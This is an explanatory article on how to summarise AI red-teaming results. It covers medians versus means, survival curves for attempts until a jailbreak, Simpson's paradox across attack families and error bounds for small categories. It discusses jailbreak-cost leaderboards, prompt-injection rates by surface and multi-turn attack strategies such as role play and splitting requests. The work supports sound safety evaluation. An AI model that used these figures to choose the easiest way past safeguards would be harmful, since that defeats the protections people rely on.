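A tester who repeats a test, or splits it into categories, ends up with several rates and usually reports one. The mean, the median (the middle value when the results are in order) and the worst result can be far apart. "Median" can also refer to three different calculations:

- The median over runs is the middle success rate from repeated runs of the same test. It stays the same however bad the runs above it are.
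- The median over categories is the middle success rate among attack families, harm categories or surfaces. Each category counts once, whatever its size, and the figure doesn't depend on how weak the system is in its worst categories.
- The median over attempts or cost is the number of attempts, or the amount of money, within which half the goals fall. It leaves out how much more the other half would take, and whether they would fall at all.

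In the invented test from the first section, the median over the five attack families was 2%. If every attack in families D and E had succeeded, the median would still have been 2%, while the mean would have risen from 8% to about 41%.

### Five runs, one of them at 19%

Suppose a tester runs the same 100 goals five times, with one attempt per goal, and gets attack success rates of 2%, 2%, 3%, 3% and 19%. The median is 3%, the mean is 5.8% and the worst run is 19%. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest runs and averages the rest, is 2.7%.

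Chance in the individual attempts can't explain the last run. If each attempt had a 2.5% chance of success, 19 or more successes in 100 would occur less than once in a billion runs. The best summary figure depends on what was different about that run.

The high result may have come from a fault in the test. If the model's server failed halfway through and returned error messages, a judge that looks only for refusal phrases would count each error as a successful attack. In that case, the median of 3% is close to what a working test would have measured, and the mean is too high. Finding the fault, repeating the run and reporting having done so would be better than relying on the median. Faults can also lower the measured success rate, because an agent that crashes before it reads a planted instruction appears to have resisted it.

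The 19% may also be real. An attack method that searches at random may have found an unusually good prompt in that run, and an attacker who finds such a prompt can keep using it. In that case, the median hides the most important result of the test. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can read the 19 flagged responses and send the same prompts again.

Adding runs makes the median less likely to reveal an occasional failure. If one run in five goes badly on average, the median will be a bad run 6% of the time with five runs and less than 0.1% of the time with 25. The same increase in runs raises the chance of seeing at least one bad run from 67% to over 99%.

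The worst run has the opposite weakness, because it tends to rise with the number of runs by chance alone. If every attempt on a system has an 8% chance of success, the highest success rate among five runs of 100 attempts will average about 11%, and among 20 runs about 13%. A worst-run figure therefore means little unless the tester also gives the number of runs.

The mean is the right figure for estimating total harm. If the five runs represented five days with 1,000 attacks each, 290 attacks would succeed. Multiplying the median success rate by the 5,000 attacks would give only 150.

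### Medians in speed tests and reinforcement learning

Computer speed tests have long used medians. SPEC, which publishes a widely used set of these tests, requires testers to run each program in its CPU 2017 suite either three times and use the median time, or twice and use the slower time. SPEC says this is meant to give some assurance that results are repeatable. The median suits a speed test because the program does the same work each time, so an unusually slow run often comes from an interruption, such as another program using the processor. The two-run rule uses the worst case, so testers can't improve their score by skipping the third run and keeping the faster of the other two.

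In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, researchers often compare algorithms across a set of Atari video games. They scale the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. A very high score on one game can dominate the mean, so researchers often report the median over games instead.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, also found problems with using the median score across games. An algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 games, then drew smaller sets of runs from the results. Published comparisons mostly used three or five runs, but a reasonably precise median required 50 to 100. The median was also biased in small samples. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs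 differed from the median with 100 by 0.03 points, more than a third of its average lead over a rival.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the combined scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than the median, so it varies less from one set of runs to another.

The argument for dropping extremes assumes that an unusual score is of little use for what the researcher wants to know. That assumption is reasonable when measuring an algorithm's general ability at games, but poor for security, because attackers look for unusual weaknesses and exploit them. In the invented test, dropping the highest and lowest families gives a trimmed mean of 2.3%, but this excludes the family with the highest rate, which an informed attacker would use. A trimmed mean is easier to defend when a researcher wants to know whether one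 attack method is generally better than another, without a single easy category deciding the result.

The performance profile, another of their recommendations, suits security tests better. It gives the share of results above each possible score. For the five families, the success rate is above 1% in three, above 3% in two and above 10% in one. Readers can see both the typical family and the weak one.

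### Goals that never fall

Attempts and costs are also difficult to summarize because testers may never achieve some goals. If a tester gives up on a goal after 100 attempts, the number needed is known only to be more than 100. Statisticians call such a value censored.

*Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, an article from Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, recommends publishing the median and 95th-percentile number of attempts to success, along with the success rate and the cost per success. The advice is useful, particularly for attacks that stop at the first success, but the median can't be determined if the attack achieves fewer than half its goals within the test's budget, and the 95th percentile can't be determined if it achieves fewer than 95% of them.

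The choice of judge can determine whether a test yields a median number of attempts to first success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a model 100 times each. An informal reading of the responses suggested that about 42% of the requests had produced at least one real success, so the median was above 100 attempts. A keyword rule counted at least one success for every request, which would put the median between 1 and 100.

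Averaging the number of attempts over only the goals an attacker achieves is misleading. Suppose an attacker achieves all ten goals against one system, after an average of 30 attempts each, but only two of the ten against another, after three and five attempts. The averages are 30 and 4, so the second system looks easier to break even though the attacker failed on eight goals. The median has the same flaw if it covers only the achieved goals.

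A survival curve solves this by showing the share of goals still unbroken after each number of attempts. The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, multiplies together the share that survives each attempt at which a goal falls:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), for all attempts i up to t,

where nᵢ is the number of goals that the tester is still attacking just before attempt i and dᵢ is the number that fall at it. Suppose a tester attacks ten goals, with a limit of 100 attempts each. Four fall, after 2, 5, 20 and 40 attempts. The provider blocks the tester's account after ten attempts at two others, and the remaining four never fall.

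| Attempt | Goals still under attack | Goals that fall | Share unbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 67% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 53% |

The calculation includes the two interrupted goals for the ten attempts that the tester made and then drops them. The curve ends at 53%, so an estimated 47% of goals fall within 100 attempts, and the median is "not reached". Treating the interrupted goals as safe would have lowered the estimate to 40%. The method assumes that the interruptions are unrelated to how close a goal was to falling. If the provider blocks accounts just as attacks start to work, the curve will be wrong.

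A tester who wants one figure can use the area under the curve up to the limit. Here it is 62, the average number of attempts an attacker would make on a goal before succeeding or giving up at 100. The four successes alone average 17 attempts.

When every goal gets the same number of attempts, the survival curve is one minus the any-of-k rate. The any-of-k rate also avoids the problem of censoring. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on Gray Swan's tracker, prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, against 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These results give a rate for both models, but a median number of attacks only for Nemotron, because Argon was compromised less than half the time. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes plotting risk against the attacker's computing effort, since one attempt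 can take orders of magnitude more computation with some attack methods than with others.

Survival methods can also show what makes a system fail sooner. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) studied AI agents that face one attack strategy after another, and estimated the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works on an agent that has resisted all the earlier ones. It used a Cox model, which multiplies each goal's baseline hazard by a constant factor for conditions such as the language of the attack. A factor of 1.5 for a language would mean a hazard 50% higher than in English. This factor may not be constant in practice. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applied several survival models to 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models under adversarial pressure, and found that important predictors violated the Cox model's assumption of a constant factor.

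### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a leaderboard in July 2026 that compares models by the cost of jailbreaking them. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They combined 67 known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and had an experienced red-teamer design 500 more. The attacks tried to get models to comply with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber).

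Each attack first faced eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, it faced 24 others, and if it again succeeded on at least half, it faced all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak, even if it worked in only one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Reported cost of finding one by random search |
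|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 are means. FAR.AI divided its total spending on random attacks, including failed ones, by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced, which avoids the mistake of averaging only the successes. Individual attackers would still spend very different amounts. If every random attack on Grok cost the same, half of attackers would find a universal jailbreak for about $40 or less, and one in 20 would have to spend more than about $170. Expertise makes a much bigger difference. On Grok, 77% of the expert attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, so someone as experienced as that red-teamer would usually need only one or two tries.

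No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI could not calculate a cost per success. It instead used the 95% upper bound on the success rate, from the previous section, to calculate a lower bound on cost. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the upper bound is 0.3%, so an attacker would need more than 330 attempts on average. The attacks share techniques and aren't fully independent, which weakens the bound. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), correctly describes the bound as the likely cost of finding a universal jailbreak in this way, if one exists.

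The post also claims that costs differed more than a hundredfold, but this compares two kinds of figure. The lower bound comes from a model of an attacker who screens each attack on eight requests, confirms the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first universal jailbreak. This model also corrects for near-duplicate attacks. Calculated the same way, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 on Grok and $307 to $581 on Gemini, depending on the domain. The lower bound is still 69 to 139 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's.

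The bound looks like a rough ceiling. It is $14,200 for every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, even though the formula includes each model's price per attempt. It is also $14,200 for an attacker who skips the screening and tests every attack on 103 requests, which should cost up to 13 times as much under the formula.

Timm and colleagues also report medians over the five domains, $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini, when they check how much their assumptions matter. The median has the advantage that it can be calculated even though biology has only a lower bound for each model. But an attacker interested in chemical weapons would pay less than the median, $102 on Grok and $307 on Gemini, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model. The launch post describes the $58 attack on Grok as working across every domain tested, which conflicts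 with the technical report, where Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak for biology even among the expert attacks.

The judge probably undercounted successes. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a recorded success rate of 75% would mean a true rate of about 98%. Missed successes probably don't explain the zeros, because reviewers read 200 responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successes.

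Timm and colleagues used only attacks fixed in advance, leaving out methods that adapt to the target's responses, which can work better on well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about earlier models, Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports that every system tested could still be jailbroken, though the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. The talk's summary gives single times with no range, so it doesn't show how much they would vary between teams of attackers.

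### Choosing the figure before seeing the results

Testers can choose a summary figure to suit their results, just as they can choose a threat model. In the example with an 8% success rate and five runs of 100 attempts, a developer who reported the lowest run would publish an average of about 5%, while a researcher promoting the attack could report the highest run and publish an average of about 11%.

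Agarwal and colleagues found that this kind of choice had affected published rankings. One algorithm, CURL, appeared to beat another, DER, partly because CURL's evaluation used the maximum of several scores instead of the usual score at the end of training. When they evaluated DER the same way, its scores were far above CURL's reported ones.

The remedy is to choose the summary figure before the test and record it, along with the number of runs and the rule for discarding a run. For example, the tester might discard and repeat any run in which more than 2% of requests return a server error. The rule has to apply to runs with low success rates as well as high ones, or the tester will investigate only the results they dislike. If an unexpected fault forces a change of plan, the tester can report the result under both plans.

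Publishing the result of every run takes almost no extra work and lets readers calculate a different summary. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a 155-case safety test for AI agents, does this for 60 cases that it ran three times. The number of successful attacks was identical in all three runs for 16 of 30 risk categories, and varied by at most one for 27. *SkillSafetyBench* presents this as evidence of stability, but the categories average only two cases each, so most counts could hardly have varied by more than one.

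## Results by attack family, harm category and surface

A tester who pools several kinds of attack into one rate is calculating a weighted average. If family f makes up a share w_f of the attempts and its attacks succeed at a rate r_f, then

pooled rate = Σ w_f × r_f,

where the shares add up to 1. The rates depend on the system and the attacker, but the shares depend only on how many goals of each kind the tester decided to write.

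In the invented test from the first section, each of the five families made up 20% of the attempts, and the total was 8%. Suppose the tester had given family E a different share and split the rest evenly among A to D, which average 1.75%. The total would be 3.3% if family E made up 5% of the attempts, and 14.3% if it made up 40%. The model is the same in both cases, and in both the tester could truthfully claim to have tried five attack families.

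The mix also changes when a tester updates a test. The invented test has 80 successes in 1,000 attempts, ten at each of 100 goals. If the tester added another 100 goals from family A, where no attack succeeds, the overall success rate would fall from 8% to 4%, or 80 successes in 2,000 attempts. If they instead dropped family A because its attacks had stopped working, the rate would rise to 10%. A rate from the new version of a test can therefore be compared with an old system's rate only if the tester also runs the old system on the new version.

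### A safer system with a worse total

If two systems face different mixes, the pooled rates can even put them in the wrong order. In this invented comparison, attacks succeed less often on system P than on system Q in both families:

| Attack family | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Multi-turn escalation | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Both | 244 of 1,000 (24.4%) | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) |

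P looks more than twice as easy to attack because 80% of its attempts came from the more effective attack family, compared with 20% of Q's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Weighting the families the same way for both systems corrects it. With equal weights, the rates are 16% for P and 22% for Q. P would have the lower rate under any shared weights because its rate is lower in each family.

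The tester can also split the 13.2-point gap into two parts. P's rates are on average 6 points lower than Q's across the two families, while the difference in mix adds 19.2 points, and 19.2 − 6 = 13.2.

Samples can become this lopsided when attackers choose where to spend their time. For the launch of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic and Gray Swan held a one-week competition in which expert red-teamers attacked several models without knowing which was which. The competition had 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browsing. Each person could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, and Anthropic reported the share of all submitted attempts that succeeded.

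Under these rules, scenarios that are harder to break attract more attempts. Suppose half of all attempts succeed in one scenario and 1% in another. Someone who keeps trying each scenario until an attempt succeeds will make about 102 attempts to get two successes. That is a success rate of about 2%, although the average of the two scenarios' rates is 25.5%. The size of this effect may differ between models. Anthropic ranked Opus 4.8 between two of its other models in this competition, and success rates for each scenario would show whether that ranking depends on how people divided their attempts among the scenarios.

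### Ways to combine families

A tester who wants one figure can choose a weight for each family instead of weighting them by number of goals. With equal weights, adding goals to one family doesn't increase its share of the average, but the average still depends on how the tester divides attacks into families. Splitting family E into two families, each with a rate of 33%, would raise the equal-weight average from 8% to 12%.

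Weighting each attack family by its expected use gives the share of real attacks that would succeed. A company could estimate these weights from the attacks in its logs. The weights go out of date when attackers learn which families work and use them more.

Weighting successful attacks by severity gives a measure of expected harm. Suppose a successful attack in family D exposes customer records and does 50 times as much damage as one in family E, which only produces rude text. Per 100 attempts, the 4 successes in D cause 4 × 50 = 200 units of harm, and the 33 in E cause 33. The developer should then fix D first, although E accounts for most of the successes. A severity-weighted total is a score, not a rate, and readers need the list of weights to interpret it. The average in CAISI's hijacking test gave equal weight to all five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to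 making a ransom demand.

The rate for the worst family, 33% in the invented test, describes an attacker who knows which technique works best. It needs no weights, but chance pushes it up when there are many small families. If a test has 20 families of ten goals each and every attempt has an 8% chance of success, the worst family's rate will average about 27%. The tester can avoid this bias by using half the goals to find the worst family and the other half to measure its rate.

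If every goal is tested with every attack family, the tester can also report the share of goals on which at least one family succeeds. Suppose four families are tested on the same goals and each succeeds on 20% of them. The combined share is 20% if they all succeed on the same goals and 80% if no two succeed on the same goal. The average and worst-family rates are 20% in both cases. The tester can't calculate the combined share for the invented test, because each of its families has its own goals.

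Researchers who study image classifiers have long run several attacks on each image and counted the image as robust only if every attack fails. In a typical test, they change the image's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and check whether the classifier still gives the right label. Because one successful attack is enough to count against the classifier, adding a weak attack can't make it look more robust, as it would if success rates were averaged across attacks.

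The rule also applies to language models, with two complications. In a jailbreak test, the judge's false positives accumulate across attack families, as they do across repeated attempts, whereas in an image test the researcher knows the correct label. The combined figure also rises with each family added, so results are comparable only between tests that used the same families and the same number of attempts per family.

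### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. In the single-turn test, they sent each model 2,006 prompts (30,090 in total) and judged one response to each. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could adapt over several messages, and there were 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations.

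| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The models rank differently in the single-turn and multi-turn tests. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning had almost the same single-turn rate, but in the multi-turn test Nova had the lowest rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest. For eight of the models, the two rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Conley and Chang conclude that buyers can't use a single-turn score to predict how well a model will resist a longer attack.

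That conclusion holds for these two tests, but the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. All three of Amazon's Nova models had multi-turn rates 26 to 35 points lower than their single-turn rates. An attacker who can send several messages can always send the single-turn prompt first, so a competent one should do at least as well on the same goals. The goals probably differed, since the content types with the highest rates included hate speech, profanity and specialized advice in the single-turn test, and murder, prompt extraction and branded content in the multi-turn test. Part of the gap may therefore be another mix effect, which running the same goals through both tests would remove.

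Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five strategy families: role play, misdirection, reframing a refused request, splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, and gradual escalation. Across all models, escalation had the lowest success rate, at 20.0%, and role play the highest, at 29.9%. Within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

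These wide gaps are weak evidence for the report's conclusion that a breakdown by strategy is essential, because the overall multi-turn rates were also 80 points apart. Grok without reasoning had high rates in all five families, so it would produce a wide gap in each even if strategy made no difference. The evidence would be stronger if the models' ranking changed from one strategy to another.

Judging such changes requires enough data for each combination of model and strategy. Dividing 1,456 conversations by 15 models and five strategies leaves about 19 conversations per combination. The published rates count attacks, and at nearly five per conversation, each combination has about 93. For a rate of 13%, typical of the less vulnerable models, the 95% margin is about ±7 points if those attacks are independent, and about ±15 points if attacks in the same conversation always succeed or fail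 together. The narrower margin would also be reasonable if each conversation contained one attack of each strategy, which is consistent with the average of nearly five.

These margins are small enough to distinguish a rate of 88% from one of 8%, but too large to support detailed claims about the safer models. If a model's true rate were 13% for every strategy, chance alone would put its highest and lowest measured rates about 8 points apart with the narrower margin and about 18 with the wider one. Conley and Chang recommend monitoring even the safer models by strategy because those models' rates vary between strategies, but some of that variation would disappear in a second test.

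Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5% and the single-turn rate from 34.2% to 24.0%. The effect is too large to be chance, and a different mix of goals can't explain it because both configurations were given the same test. A report that listed only the model's name would have omitted a setting that roughly halved the multi-turn rate. Other models may respond differently.

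Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. In its summary, it argues that if no model withstands persistent attacks, customers need protection outside the model, and it says the findings are meant to inform its product Cisco AI Defense. Cisco also relied on success labels from its existing testing process and didn't recheck them for the report. However, it publishes the number of attacks in its categories and warns readers about small groups, which makes the results easier to scrutinize than most vendors' figures.

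### Anthropic's results by surface

Anthropic's system cards give separate prompt injection results for different surfaces. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic reports these rates with extended thinking and no added safeguards:

| Surface | Scenarios | Attempts allowed per scenario | One-attempt rate | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
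| Graphical interface | 14 | 200 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Web browser | 389 | 10 | 0.29% | 2.06% |

The counts of 40 coding scenarios and 14 interface scenarios are inferences from the card's 200-attempt rates. Every coding rate is a multiple of 2.5% (1/40), and every interface rate is a multiple of about 7.1% (1/14).

According to the card, the 200 attempts mentioned in press coverage of the coding result were 200 attempts at each goal, so the sample size is the 40 scenarios. With no successes in 40 independent scenarios, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios this attacker could break in 200 attempts is 7.2%. A bound of 1.5% would apply if the sample were 200 independent attempts.

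The attackers differed as well as the surfaces, so the surface alone may not explain the gap between 0% in coding and 78.6% on the graphical interface. The earlier interface attacker had failed completely against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, so Anthropic had Gray Swan supply a stronger one. The earlier attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. Without extended thinking, it succeeded on 0.29% of single attempts and broke 7.14% of scenarios, or one in 14, within 200 attempts. Anthropic expects lower rates in practice than the stronger attacker achieved, because that attacker worked in simplified scenarios where the model could always find the injected text.

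Three months later, for the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan trained a new coding attacker on earlier models, including Opus 4.6, because the existing one could no longer break the latest models. The new attacker broke 57.5% of the 40 coding scenarios on Opus 4.8 within 200 attempts, with thinking on and no safeguards, and 60% on Opus 4.7. The perfect coding result for Opus 4.6 therefore showed the limits of one attacker and was weak evidence that coding is a safe surface.

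The Opus 4.8 card also shows how much the answer to a simple question can depend on the surface. These are one-attempt rates, with thinking on and safeguards off unless the heading says otherwise:

| Surface | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8, safeguards on | Opus 4.8, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 2.09% | 17.44% |
| Graphical interface | 0.46% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 6.21% |
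| Web browser | 40.0% | 31.5% | 0.5% | 17.8% |

Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding and on the graphical interface, but better in the browser. Which model is safer overall depends on how much weight each surface gets. If the three surfaces count equally, the average is 14.3% for Opus 4.7 and 15.2% for Opus 4.8. If browsing counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, the averages are 20.7% for Opus 4.7 and 19.3% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is safer overall when browsing counts for more than about 40% of the total.

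The browser comparison also favors Opus 4.8 because professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the other models. VentureBeat describes the browser attacker as adapting in real time, but the attacks on Opus 4.8 were fixed. Anthropic acknowledges that these attacks may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

Turning thinking on cut the rate from 17.4% to 7.0% on the coding surface but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% on the browser surface. The average over the three surfaces rose only from 13.8% to 15.2%, so publishing the average alone would hide both of these larger effects. Testers therefore can't use Grok's improvement with reasoning on to predict what a similar setting will do for another model on another surface.

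Safeguards cut successful attacks by 98% in the browser but only 28% on the graphical interface. VentureBeat advises buyers to look up the rate for the surface their agent will use. It notes that the browser rate of 0.5% comes from Anthropic's own products with all their safeguards. Companies that build on the model through Anthropic's API don't get those safeguards, according to VentureBeat, so the 31.5% rate without them is closer to their situation.

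Even these averages combine slightly different measures. As in the Opus 4.5 test, the browser rate leaves out attacks that the model never viewed. Newer models have since replaced both versions of Opus.

### A category with one clear violation

A breakdown by harm category is only as reliable as the tester's labels. Chu and colleagues compared jailbreak methods using 160 requests, ten for each of 16 harm categories. They reported that jailbreaks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest rate of any category, although OpenAI's policy prohibited them.

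Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with the policy. They judged that answering one would clearly violate it, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly be allowed. A model that refused only the clear violation would have a success rate of 90% in this category, so the reported rate is compatible with a model that enforces the policy.

Dropping the doubtful requests would leave the category with a single goal, and if an attack failed on that goal, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be 95%. The tester would need to write new requests and have at least two people check each one against the policy before the test. Because seven of the ten cases were borderline, careful reviewers might disagree, so the tester should publish how often they disagree.

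Results for plain requests can reveal such problems early. Chu and colleagues found that in some categories, including adult content, 80 to 94% of requests succeeded without any jailbreak. A rate that high could mean that the models are unsafe or that most of the requests were harmless.

### How small a category can be

Splitting results by attack family, harm category or surface leaves fewer goals in each group. If attacks achieve none of the ten goals in a category, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% using a one-sided bound, or 31% using an exact two-sided interval. A row of zeros in a table of small categories is therefore weak evidence that the system is safe in all of them.

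Most cells in Cisco's grid of models and content categories contain five attacks, so their rates can only be multiples of 20%. Zero successes in five independent attacks are consistent with a true rate of up to 45%. Conley and Chang print the grid in an appendix and tell readers not to treat its cells as precise. In the main text, they pool all 15 models and leave out categories with fewer than 50 attacks. The pooled rates range from 3.7% for bomb threats (2 of 54 attacks) to 61.3% for murder (46 of 75). Pooling makes the category rates more stable, but each is an average over 15 very different models.

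Results from small groups of scenarios are especially misleading when one success is enough to count a scenario as broken. On the graphical interface, Opus 4.8's 200-attempt rate with thinking on was 50.0% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic explains in a footnote that the whole increase came from one of the 14 scenarios, where one of 200 attempts succeeded with safeguards and none did without them. The safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate in the same test.

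A tester can set a minimum category size for publishing a rate by deciding what success rate a result of zero successes should rule out. With no successes, a category needs 29 independent goals to bring the one-sided 95% upper bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. Repeated attempts at the same goals don't count towards these numbers. A test with 20 categories would then need 580 or 1,180 goals. If a category is too small, the tester can merge it with related ones before seeing the results or publish only its counts, since "0 of 10" is harder to misread than "0%".

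### Twenty chances of a false alarm

Suppose a developer compares a new version of a model with the old one in 20 categories. If nothing has changed, the categories are independent, and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report that highlights the one category with a statistically significant change may therefore be describing noise.

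The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With 20 categories, each comparison has to reach the 0.25% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose each category has ten goals and no attack succeeded on the old version. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, attacks on the new version would have to succeed on five of the ten goals for the difference to reach the 5% level, and on eight with the correction.

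The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the categories that the tester flags. The tester sorts the m p-values (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed) from smallest to largest, and finds the largest position i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ (i/m) × 5%.

They then flag that category and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.02 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the tester would flag all five. With Bonferroni's limit of 0.0025, they would flag only one. With Benjamini-Hochberg, they would flag three, because the third p-value is below 3/20 × 0.05 = 0.0075, while the fourth and fifth exceed their limits of 0.01 and 0.0125.

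In a safety test, missing a weakness is usually worse than taking an unnecessary second look, so it makes sense to choose categories for investigation with a lenient rule and then test them again with new goals. A category that looked bad by chance will usually look normal the second time. Only the new goals should count towards the final estimate, because the tester picked the category for its high rate on the old ones.

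Conley and Chang propose that a company track the three prompt techniques and three content types with the highest single-turn rates, and hold a release for review if any of them gets more than 3 points worse. They chose 3 points to exceed the largest margin of error for any model, which was 2.11 points. But that margin applies to all 2,006 prompts, and each technique or content type covers only some of them. For a group of 100 prompts with a rate of 25%, an unchanged model would appear to get more than 3 points worse about 30% of the time if the two results were independent. With six independent groups like this, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than 80%. Reusing the same prompts makes false alarms less common, since many prompts will get the same verdict both times, but the threshold should still depend on the size of the group.

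### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a middle option between one pooled rate and 20 separate ones. A statistical model estimates every category's rate at once and moves each estimate towards the overall average, with larger shifts for categories with less data. Statisticians call such models hierarchical because goals belong to categories and categories belong to the whole test. The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES software fits these models to AI test results.

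A simple version assumes that the categories' true rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. If s of n goals in a category fall, the estimate is

(s + α) / (n + α + β).

The formula treats α + β as a number of extra goals that fall at the average rate. Suppose the average is 8% and α + β is 20, so α is 1.6. The estimates are then:

| Result in the category | Separate estimate | Partially pooled estimate |
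|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 5.3% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 15.3% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 26.3% |

A category's estimate moves about two thirds of the way to the average if the category has ten goals, and one sixth of the way if it has 100. The category with no successes also gets a tighter upper bound, because the other categories provide evidence about what rates are plausible. Its true rate has a 95% chance of being below about 13%, whereas its ten goals alone give an upper bound of 26%.

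The model estimates α and β from how much the categories differ, so the tester doesn't choose them by hand. If the observed rates vary no more than chance would produce, α + β will be large and every estimate will be close to the average, but if the rates differ widely, α + β will be small and each estimate will stay close to that category's separate estimate. The invented test has only five families, which give little information about how much families differ in general, so a careful model also has to account for uncertainty in α and β. Partial pooling also reduces false alarms, because it moves the extreme rates that small categories produce by chance toward the average.

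Pooling can also hide a real weakness. If attacks succeed on five of ten goals about chemical weapons, the model above reduces the estimate from 50% to 22%. That is reasonable if the tester has no advance knowledge that sets the category apart from the others, but not if the developer has just removed a filter for chemistry. A tester can keep such a category out of the pool, or use a distribution that allows for a few extreme categories. The raw counts should appear next to the pooled estimates, so that readers can see when the model has moved a high rate towards the average.

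A hierarchical model can estimate the effects of family, category and surface together. Five families, 16 categories and four surfaces make 320 combinations, so 1,000 goals leave about three per combination. A model that adds one effect for each family, category and surface has only 25 effects to estimate. But it assumes that a technique that works unusually well on one surface does so on all of them, and the effect of thinking on Opus 4.8 shows that such patterns can reverse. The tester can add a term for each combination and shrink those terms towards zero, so that an estimate departs from the additive pattern only where the data are strong enough.

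## What another tester needs to reproduce a result

Nobody can repeat a calculation like partial pooling from a published percentage. An outsider needs the counts behind it, and to check the counts as well they need enough detail to run the test again. "Reproducing a result" can therefore mean quite different checks:

- Recomputing means taking the original tester's logs and calculating the figure again. This catches arithmetic mistakes, unreported exclusions and mislabelled rates, such as an any-of-k rate presented as a one-attempt rate. It can't reveal that the test itself was poor.
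- Rerunning means sending the same goals and attacks to the same system. This shows whether the original figure was partly luck, or depended on something in the tester's setup that nobody wrote down. If the judge always makes a certain mistake, it will make it again.
- Testing anew means writing new goals or attacks for the same threat model and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. This is the most demanding check, but a disagreement is hard to interpret, because the goals, the attacker's skill and the judge may all have differed.

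A tester can also send the saved responses to a different judge, as Erez and colleagues did with Garak. This checks the verdicts without rerunning the target model.

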